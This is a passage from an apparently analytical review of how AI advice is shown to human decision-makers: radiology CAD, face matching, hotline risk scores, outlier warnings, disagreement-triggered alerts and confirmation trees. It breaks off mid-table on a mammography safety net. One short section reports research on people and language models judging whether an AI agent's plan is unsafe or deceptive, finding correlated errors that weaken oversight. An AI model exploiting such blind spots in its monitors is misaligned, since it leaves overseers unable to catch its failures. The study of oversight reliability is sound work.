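Some CAD systems also look for only one kind of abnormality. *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography* (2014), a trial protocol, notes that CAD for the colon has limited ability to detect masses. Radiologists who start from its marks therefore need to search the unmarked areas afterwards. The FDA suggests a warning label telling users not to rely solely on a device's output and to review all of the patient's images. The second-reader rule makes that review part of the procedure. It is a precaution against errors of omission that does not require radiologists to tell which marks are wrong.

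### Pointing to a place or giving a verdict

Boone and colleagues provide some evidence that the rule helps. Sixteen experienced radiologists looked for polyps in CT scans of the colon without help, with concurrent CAD and with CAD as a second reader. They read each patient's scan three times, at least a month apart, and the researchers randomised the order of the methods. The results below cover 102 patients, 56 of whom had polyps.

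| | Without CAD | Concurrent | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with polyps whom radiologists identified | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Patients without polyps whom radiologists cleared | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

To combine the two measures, Boone and colleagues used a survey in which patients and health professionals accepted about six false alarms for each additional patient found to have polyps, and assumed that a quarter of the people being screened would have polyps. The net benefit was 6.0 points for second-reader CAD (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 10.5) and 3.2 points for concurrent CAD (−1.9 to 8.3). Only the second-reader benefit was clearly above zero, but the intervals overlap a great deal, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. The advantage amounts to about two more patients identified out of every 100 with polyps.

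Ten radiologists with no experience of these scans also read them, both without help and with concurrent CAD. With CAD, they identified many more patients (53.2% against 39.1%) and spent 8.9 minutes per patient instead of 11.2. Experienced radiologists took slightly longer with concurrent CAD. Boone and colleagues suspect that the inexperienced group paid less attention to parts of the colon without marks. If so, these are the radiologists who most need to finish their own search first, but the study did not test them with second-reader CAD.

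A smaller study found the opposite of the result for experienced radiologists. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) asked three radiologists to judge 500 breast ultrasounds. Here the radiologists and the AI judged the same marked lesions, and the AI rated each one on a scale from benign to malignant. The researchers measured how often a radiologist would give a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen malignant lesion than to a randomly chosen benign one. On this measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

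The radiologists averaged 0.75 without help, 0.78 when they saw the AI's rating after giving their own, and 0.82 when they saw it from the start. All three improved significantly when they saw the rating from the start, and none did when they answered first. The AI alone scored 0.86. But every radiologist did the answer-first session before the other one, so practice or memory of the cases may explain some of the difference, although the sessions were four weeks apart. Staff of Koios Medical, a company that sells this kind of software, co-wrote the study.

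Barinov and colleagues offer a good explanation for why the order might matter more in their task than in detection. A CAD mark on a colon scan flags a possible abnormality, and a radiologist can check that place without withdrawing anything she has already reported. An AI that rates a lesion as malignant after she has called it benign contradicts her, and she may defend her answer. On this view, answering first does little harm when the software adds places to look, but makes people less willing to consider the software's answer when it rates something they have already judged. The veterinary task was closer to the second case, since the radiologists had judged all 33 findings before the AI's answers appeared.

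The two tasks also differ in how good the software was. In the ultrasound study, the AI was better than every radiologist, so any format that made them follow it more closely would have improved their scores. The same was true of the AI for dog X-rays, by a smaller margin. Neither result is much evidence about what happens when a radiologist is better than the software and could be misled by it.

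Broader reviews do not settle which order is better. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that CAD for chest scans is faster in the concurrent format, with minimally poorer performance, but describes the evidence as limited and mixed. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), Singh, Gunda and colleagues reviewed seven studies of CAD for lung nodules. Radiologists found more nodules with CAD than without it, in either format. Second-reader CAD added an average of 78 seconds per scan and concurrent CAD saved 11, but neither change was statistically significant. The studies in each format used different scans, radiologists and software, so the review cannot show how much of any difference came from the order.

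Much of the research on radiology AI also uses the second-reader order for convenience. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) explains that reading without help first keeps the AI from influencing the baseline. Hospitals that show the output immediately may get a different result.

Experience may protect some professionals even without a first answer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. For the most experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both conditions. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because each group gave only 30 readings per condition and because wrong suggestions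 strongly influenced even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. The aneurysm study also did not test whether answering first would have helped the inexperienced readers.

### Cadets who identified aircraft first

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

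Everyone identified the aircraft before receiving advice, so the experiment used the predict-first format without testing it.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. In the study's statistical model, which covers only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates are 8.3% and 18.2%. On either measure, the cadets were misled about half as often as the public.

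Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep her first answer when an AI disagrees. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

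The cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures seem to overstate under-reliance, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and then got the same answer from the AI therefore seems to have counted as rejecting its advice. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the figures would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who were often guessing.

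The experiment could measure only errors of commission. People had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would have overlooked a problem because the AI did not flag it.

### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations whenever they wished. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Part of the design varied what physicians saw with the recommendations. The control group saw them alone, while the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Three other language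 models from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the treatment group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The trial varied the nudge but let physicians choose whether to reach a diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT. Some may have done so and others may have consulted it immediately, so the result is not evidence for or against answering first.

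The traffic light resembles the red warning in the last apartment experiment, but other models produced it, as they would have to in a clinic. Those models could also fail on the same unusual patient, and a green light beside a wrong recommendation might make a physician less likely to question the recommendation.

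## Do people notice when an input is unlike what the model was trained on?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either predict first or see the model's output straight away, and then measured whether they notice outliers. In the closest studies, which use unfamiliar or faulty inputs, people sometimes depart from the model more when it is likely to be wrong, but they may do so without recognising that anything is unusual. Automatic warnings have better experimental support, although software can only warn about what is in its data.

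People have to notice different things depending on what is wrong with the input. The three-bathroom apartment has a rare combination of ordinary features, which a person could see from the listing alone.

An input can also come from a different population than the training data. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in their demographics, which statisticians call covariate shift. If a model is trained at one hospital and used at another, a doctor at the second may see nothing odd about a patient who is typical there but rare in the training data. She would need to know whose records the model was trained on, and making her own prediction first won't tell her that.

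Sometimes the input or output is corrupted. If a database returns zero arrests for a man who has had six, the model may work as designed and still return a misleading score. Making a prediction first helps a person catch this only if they have another source for the facts. Someone who reads the same faulty record will probably make the same mistake as the model.

### Young defendants and short biographies

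Researchers usually test people and a model on cases drawn at random from the same pool as the model's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued that this overstates how well the model would perform in practice and leaves people little to contribute. They expected people to contribute more on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data.

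Participants did three tasks. In two, they saw a short profile of a criminal defendant and predicted whether the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release (in one task) or reoffend within two years (in the other). In the third, they read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, including surgeon and teacher.

The researchers trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the out-of-distribution inputs. The researchers chose these cutoffs to make the models' accuracy drop as much as possible, so the experiment shows how people respond to a serious shift but doesn't measure how serious a typical shift is.

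For each task, 1,296 online workers each judged ten familiar and ten out-of-distribution cases. The researchers divided them into six groups: one had no AI, two saw the AI's predictions and explanations only during their training, and three also saw them beside every test case. Nobody answered a test case and then saw the AI's prediction, so the experiment included the concurrent format but not the predict-first one.

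The table shows how often people without AI and the AI alone were right.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, out-of-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's advantage over people shrank in all three tasks and disappeared in the pretrial task. People were also worse at judging the younger defendants in that task, but the gap closed because their accuracy fell by five points while the AI's fell by 13. People did better on the out-of-distribution cases only in the task with short biographies, where the AI stayed well ahead.

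Seeing the AI's predictions made little difference to this. On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the AI. On out-of-distribution cases, a few groups were slightly more accurate than the AI in the two tasks about defendants, but none of these differences was significant.

In the pretrial task, all six groups agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes on such cases. But one of the groups had never seen the AI's predictions, so its members could agree with them only by coincidence. Agreement may therefore have dropped just because people's own judgements matched the AI's less often for young defendants, without anyone noticing a mistake or doubting the AI. The five groups that had some contact with the AI also agreed less often with its correct predictions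 for young defendants.

People showed even less sign of noticing unusual inputs in the other tasks. In the reoffending task, only one of the three groups that could see the AI's predictions during the test followed significantly fewer wrong ones for younger defendants. In the profession task, none of the groups did so for short biographies, and one agreed with the AI more often on them than on long ones, perhaps because the shorter texts left people less sure of their own answers. So an unfamiliar input can make people rely on the model more if it also gives them less information.

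Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations, which let people change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Compared with simple highlighting of the important features, these explanations neither improved accuracy nor reduced agreement with wrong predictions, even though changing a defendant's age might have exposed a model that had learned nothing about young people. In the two tasks about defendants, people still found the interactive explanations more useful than highlighting.

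In the pretrial task, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age as a major influence on their own predictions. Age was what separated the familiar defendants from the unfamiliar ones, yet these people judged the young defendants no better than other participants did. People can pay attention to age without knowing that the model was not trained on anyone that young.

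Before they start using a model, people may need to learn that its inputs can differ from its training data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on models under covariate shift, and *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how teaching lay people about machine learning affects that reliance. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a different kind of lesson, an exercise in debugging an AI. All three concern reliance, which a lesson could change without making anyone better at recognising a particular unusual case.

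### Hotline workers and faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies what happened when a software fault corrupted a model's scores in real use. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the model in August 2016 to help staff at its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The model uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data to produce a score from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval if they decide not to investigate the cases it rates riskiest.

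The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Workers often made the right decision despite a score that was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the cases investigated, the county provided services in more than half of those scored too low and 15% of the others.

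Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated overscored families less often than correctly scored ones only in the highest range of displayed scores. Some cases were mistakenly given the label that requires a supervisor's approval, and workers investigated 57% of these, compared with 66% of all cases with that label.

A study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found a different pattern among Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations distorted by human error. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Which errors professionals correct may depend on how they were already inclined to decide.

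Hotline workers may have done all this without noticing that a score was wrong. The score was only one of the things they were supposed to consider, so a worker who heard an alarming call and saw a score of 12 could order an investigation without suspecting that the 12 was wrong. Underscored families also had more worrying records than other families with the same displayed score, and workers who gave those records some weight would have investigated more of the underscored families. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the model's inputs, which implies that they didn't discover it from the scores alone.

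The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. They drew on records that could have changed since the call, such as who was suspected of the abuse. If an investigation led to some of these changes, a family's original score might look too low partly because workers had investigated the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

The researchers don't mention workers recording a decision before seeing the score. But workers had their own information from the call and could look up the correct records in the county's system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the model was introduced would do as well. A predict-first format might help new workers practice reading the records on their own, but the study can't show this.

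### Testing people on rare cases

A direct test would compare the two formats on unusual inputs, and some earlier experiments did part of this. The apartment experiments included outliers but did not compare the formats. The study of veterinary radiologists compared the formats but measured how the radiologists responded to wrong outputs, not to unusual inputs.

Outliers are rare in practice, and people who see several in a row will start to expect them. This makes it hard to collect many answers from each person under realistic conditions. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 12 of the 16 images each person labelled were out-of-distribution. That is reasonable for comparing displays, but very different from the situation of an estate agent who sees one very unusual apartment a year. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem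 by showing each person only two odd apartments, but two answers per person provide very little data.

Suppose each person sees one outlier, and 30% notice it in the concurrent format and 40% in the predict-first format. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

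The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the chosen chance of detecting a real effect. The experiment would need about 700 people in all, or about 2,750 if answering first raised the share only from 30% to 35%.

Showing each person a second outlier helps less than one might think, because people who notice one are more likely to notice the other. If the correlation between noticing one and noticing the other is 0.5, each group needs about 265 people, compared with 177 if they were unrelated. Showing each person ten outliers would lower that only to about 195, and by then people would be expecting them.

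Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned their first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed two versions of the model on ordinary apartments, for which each person gave ten answers. With only one outlier per person, groups of about 250, like theirs, could reliably detect a rise from 30% to 42% in the share of people who noticed it, but not a much smaller rise.

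Making outliers as rare as they are in practice means people have to judge many more cases. If one case in 50 is an outlier, 700 people have to judge 35,000 cases in total to produce 700 answers about outliers. Online workers could do this at some expense, but it would be very hard to find 700 radiologists.

Researchers also need to know the right answer. An invented outlier, such as the three-bathroom apartment, has no true price, and real outliers can be hard to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues searched their data for an unusual apartment that both versions of their model would misprice by the same amount, but found none.

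Even when the true price is known, it may be unclear how far people should have departed from the model's prediction. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find bias in AI-assisted decisions and found that only ten gave participants enough information to justify the claim. This standard is hard to meet with outliers. People can't judge how much to trust the model on a strange case unless they know roughly how often such cases occur and how badly the model handles them, but telling them this alerts them to watch for such cases.

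Asking people whether they noticed anything unusual has a similar effect. Once they hear the question, they will look for oddities in the next case, so researchers can safely ask it only after the last case.

### Leaving the warning to software

A program can check every case the same way, however rare outliers are. The simplest check is whether each feature falls within its range in the training data. The three-bathroom apartment could easily pass this check.

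A better check allows for how features usually go together. For two features, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be how many standard deviations each lies above or below its average, and let *r* be the correlation between them. A common measure of how unusual the combination is, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, is then

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms have a correlation of 0.7. An apartment that is one standard deviation below average in bedrooms and 1.5 standard deviations above average in bathrooms has an unusualness score (squared Mahalanobis distance) of 10.5. An apartment that is one standard deviation above average in bedrooms and 1.5 above in bathrooms scores only 2.3. If the features follow a bell curve, about 1% of apartments score above 9.2, so a detector with a threshold of 9.2 would flag the first apartment and pass the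 second.

However, the detector has to check the right features. The two-feature price formula ignores bedrooms, so a detector that checked only the formula's inputs might also miss the problem.

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested how much such alerts help. They expected people to adjust an AI's predictions by similar amounts on ordinary cases and outliers, even though outliers need larger adjustments. In their first experiment, people who saw a mix of the two made predictions that were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers.

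In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement, a message that a case was ordinary, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the alerts still worked when some cases lay just outside the range of the training data.

This evidence is stronger than that from the red warning in the last apartment experiment because it also covers endorsements and borderline cases. But people still made sizable errors. If the mixture did as much harm in the second experiment as in the first, people with both alerts would still have been 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case. The experiments also didn't compare alerts with asking people for their own prediction first, so we can't tell from them which works better or whether they would work well together.

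A detector would miss some of the most serious problems. The hotline's software fault replaced facts with zeros, and families with no record are common, so many of the corrupted cases would have looked ordinary. To catch them, the county would have needed to check the model's inputs against the stored records. A detector would also miss Meehl's man with the broken leg, because the data don't include the injury. A person who has heard the call or seen the man has information the detector lacks, and making her own prediction first might encourage her to use it.

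People who see an alert also still have to work out whether the model is wrong and what to do instead. In the pretrial task, for example, a detector could correctly flag every defendant under 25 as unlike the training data. But people without AI were right about those defendants 56% of the time and the AI 55%, so anyone who responded to the flag by trusting their own judgement would have been barely more accurate.

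Some systems go further and hand doubtful cases to a person, which researchers call selective prediction. The model's own confidence doesn't reliably identify these cases, because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the categories it was trained on and can assign high confidence to an input that belongs to none of them. Pearson et al. (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead estimate the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and use this to divide cases between the model and people. Their methods outperformed earlier ones at detecting fraud.

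The designer of such a system must then decide whether to show people the model's prediction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified images. Seeing the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 50.6% to 41.9% on images the model got wrong, and raised it by 5.1 percentage points on images the model got right. At these rates, showing the prediction improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 63% of the time (8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1)), and it may well be right less often than that on the cases it hands over.

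People who didn't see the model's prediction were still not a reliable check on it. They were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, about what they would have got by guessing. The same images tended to be hard for both people and the model, so a person's first answer would often have been little help on the images the model got wrong.

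## Is it better to show the model's output only when the two answers differ?

If a person and a model answer the same question separately and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Designers can use this to catch errors, either by showing the model's output only when the answers differ or by asking a second person to decide between them. These designs raise average accuracy, and one of them has found cancers in everyday screening. But they don't flag cases where the person and the model make the same mistake, and people make more mistakes on the cases that models get wrong.

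### Advice only after a conflict

Kokje and colleagues tested conditional display in their Experiment 2, using the same face-matching task and an AI that was again right on 37 of every 40 pairs (92.5%). Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer shown alongside, and 40 with conditional display, in varying orders. The researchers had told them that disagreeing with the AI did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

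People did better with either format than without AI, and the two formats did not differ significantly overall. When people saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, their average accuracy was 93.17%, marginally above the AI's own. They switched to the AI's answer in 43.58% of the cases where the two differed.

The similar overall scores hide a difference in each direction. The error rates that Kokje and colleagues report imply the following accuracies.

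| | Concurrent | Conditional display |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Pairs the AI got right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Pairs the AI got wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |

Showing the AI's answer only when it differed from the person's was significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. For pairs the AI got wrong, about 26 of every 100 first answers repeated its mistake, so no alert appeared. The other 74 were right and triggered an alert, after which people kept 62 of them and changed 12.

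Kokje and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the 26 shared mistakes, and they point out that conditional display does better than the concurrent format once these are excluded. That comparison is not quite fair, because it excludes people who would have failed anyway from conditional display but not from the concurrent format. In the concurrent format, people were wrong 28 times out of 100, and most of them would presumably have made the same mistake without help. By this estimate, the wrong advice caused two or three extra errors per 100 in the concurrent format and 12 with conditional display. The shared mistakes limit conditional display to 74% accuracy, but most of the gap between the formats comes from people who abandoned a right answer after seeing the alert.

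Conditional display looks better on the measure of over-reliance, which fell from 2.12% of all answers in the concurrent format to 0.90%. But this measure counts only people who saw the wrong advice. Another 1.92% of answers matched the AI's mistake without any alert, bringing the total to 2.82%, more than in the concurrent format.

These results come from 258 answers per format about nine pairs of faces, so the exact rates could easily be different with other faces. Compared with the concurrent format, conditional display raised accuracy by 1.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 9.3 points when the AI was wrong. This is the opposite of the pattern in the meal experiment, where forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. If the rates for faces held in general, conditional display would beat the concurrent format only with an AI that was right more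 than about 85% of the time. A model may well be less accurate than that on outliers, even if it is more accurate on ordinary cases.

### What silence means

Participants knew that the AI's answer would appear only if it differed from theirs, so when nothing appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed. Conditional display gives people the same information as an ordinary predict-first format. The only difference is that they can't revise an answer the AI agrees with, which few would want to do. Conditional display probably has little effect on final answers, though it saves a step on about 85% of the pairs. Kokje and colleagues did not include an ordinary predict-first format, so their experiment can't confirm this.

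People responded to the alerts fairly sensibly. The AI was right in about 64% of the conflicts. Always switching to its answer would have matched its 92.5% accuracy, and never switching would have left participants at the 88.3% accuracy of their first answers. Participants switched in 59% of the conflicts in which the AI was right and 16% of those in which it was wrong, so they did slightly better than they would have with either rule. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake, but they were no more confident when they correctly switched than when they made a mistake.

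Professionals may be harder to persuade. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, and 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If the output appeared only when the two answers differed, these radiologists would see it only in the cases where few of them said they trusted it.

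With prices, the designer also has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alert. Suppose the margin is $200,000. Anna, who priced the three-bathroom apartment at $900,000, gets an alert when the model returns $1.5 million, but someone who answers $1.4 million does not. The same margin would also produce many alerts on ordinary apartments, because lay people's price estimates are rough. A wider margin would reduce these alerts but also flag fewer outliers.

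### A second person to break the tie

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the case goes to a second person instead of back to the first. The second person's answer is final, so nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI.

Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. If all errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the tree is right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when one of them is right and the second person agrees:

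accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

With *h* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.77, this is

0.539 + 0.113 + 0.162 ≈ 0.81

The tree is right 81% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI. It needs a second person in 39% of cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with giving people AI advice, using ten datasets from earlier studies with more than 41,000 answers. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI and worked out what the tree would have produced for every possible pair of people, so nobody actually served as a tiebreaker.

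| Task | When people with advice saw it | Cases needing a tiebreaker | Tree's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | From the start | 49% | 6.7 |
| Rearrest of offenders | After a first answer | 38% | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions, 24 images | After a first answer | 35% | 4.7 |
| Deepfake videos | After a first answer | 42% | 4.6 |
| Skin lesions, 196 images | After a first answer | 33% | 3.3 |
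| False news headlines | From the start | 48% | 3.0 |
| Colonoscopy clips, experts | In a later session | 20% | 2.2 |
| Tone of book reviews | From the start | 22% | 2.2 |
| Colonoscopy clips, non-experts | In a later session | 25% | 1.1 |
| Tone of beer reviews | From the start | 30% | 0.3 |

The tree was ahead in all ten datasets, although in four of them the uncertainty interval included zero. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but more than half of the pooled cases were lay people's predictions of rearrest. Weighting the datasets equally gives an average advantage of 3.4 points.

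Part of the tree's advantage comes from having another person. People with advice worked alone, while the tree used an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people per case. The tree's advantage over advice was largest for the least accurate third of people, at 8 points, and was 1.9 points for the most accurate third. Anyone paired with a tiebreaker from the least accurate third would have done better with advice. When the AI also explained its answers, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

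### Winning on average and losing on outliers

The tree's advantage comes entirely from cases the AI gets right. Berger and colleagues report the following results.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tree's accuracy compared with people given advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| People who ended with the right answer after disagreeing with the AI | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreakers who gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |

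After a conflict, people with advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. That served them badly when the AI was right and well when it was wrong. (The 34% and 80% are rough, because in four datasets different people had worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds.)

The tree does poorly when the AI is wrong because the first person has to be right to cause a disagreement, and then the second person has to be right as well. With *h* = 0.70, the chance of both is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. One person who answers first and keeps a right answer 80% of the time ends up right in 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 of these cases.

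The tree is still more accurate across all cases. When the AI is right, the one person starts out right 70% of the time and adopts the right answer in 34% of the remaining cases, for an accuracy of about 80%. Combining this with the 56% accuracy when the AI is wrong gives about 75% overall. The tree's overall accuracy is 81%, though it is seven points less accurate than the one person on the AI's mistakes.

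When the AI is wrong, the tree catches the mistake with probability *h* × *h*, and one person who answers first catches it with probability 0.80 × *h*, where *h* is the share of people who would get the case right on their own. The tree therefore does better only if *h* is above 80%. The harder the case, the worse the tree does relative to one person. If only 30% of people would notice that the three-bathroom apartment is overpriced, two people in a row would both notice 9% of the time, while one person who answers first would notice and keep that answer 24% of the time.

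By the published averages, the tree beats advice as long as the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases (11.9 / (11.9 + 10.4)). Most models in use are well above that overall, but someone worried about outliers needs to know how often the model is right on outliers. A better tiebreaker would help. If the second person is an expert who is right on 90% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the tree's accuracy on those cases is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, which is higher than the 0.56. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for this role, since most cases never reach the tiebreaker.

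### The same cases are hard for both

Tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the two rates would be the same. The true difference in difficulty between the cases the AI got right and wrong is probably larger, because tiebreakers saw the AI's mistakes only when the first person was right, and those should have been the easier ones.

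*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which set out the method in detail, found the same problem in six datasets, where people and AI agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets.

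Overlapping errors can explain this. The paper adapts the formula to related answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If the accuracies stay the same but kappa is 0.3 between the two people and between the first person and the AI, the tree's accuracy falls from 81% to 76%, just below the AI's 77%.

Recent language models also tend to get the same items wrong as people do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was deceptive. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On the items the model got wrong, the most common human answer was right only 36.7% of the time.

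People who first saw up to three possible answers from the AI, in random order and with reasons, were right on 20.6% of the items the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. The researchers caution that they did not design the comparison to show cause and effect. Still, the results suggest that people's answers should be collected before they see the AI's if those answers are meant as a check on the AI.

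A second AI may be an even weaker check than a person. In this study, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the errors of two models from different companies correlated at 0.60.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that language models' forecasting errors also tend to go in the same direction as people's. Telling a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it. The paper also proves that someone who doesn't know exactly how good a model's forecasts are can be sure of gaining by giving them some weight if the model's errors tend to offset her own. If the errors tend to go the same way, she can be sure only if the model is informative enough, or her own forecasts are poor enough, to make up for it.

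A disagreement alarm misses the model's mistakes when people make the same ones. People repeated 26% of the model's mistakes with the faces and a little over 40% in the ten datasets, where the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases and people disagreed with its wrong answer in only 13% of all cases. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the human answer was also wrong on 63% of the AI's mistakes, but some items had more than two possible answers, so a few of these may have been different mistakes that would still have set off an alarm.

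How often people and the model fail together should depend on why the model fails. A blurred photograph or a faint tumour gives both too little information, so they will tend to fail together. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, and the median error rate among human readers for these lesions was 62.6%. The price formula, by contrast, fails on the three-bathroom apartment because it can't represent something that people know about homes. Disagreement should be a better warning of this kind of failure, as long as people judge the apartment themselves instead of applying the formula.

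### A safety net for mammograms

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of AI software at 12 sites in this programme. The study covered 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the software.

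The software includes a "safety net" that alerts the radiologist to only one kind of disagreement. She reads the mammogram first. If she judges it normal but the AI has rated it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she has to accept or reject the alert.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Mammograms the AI rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts that radiologists saw | 2,233 |
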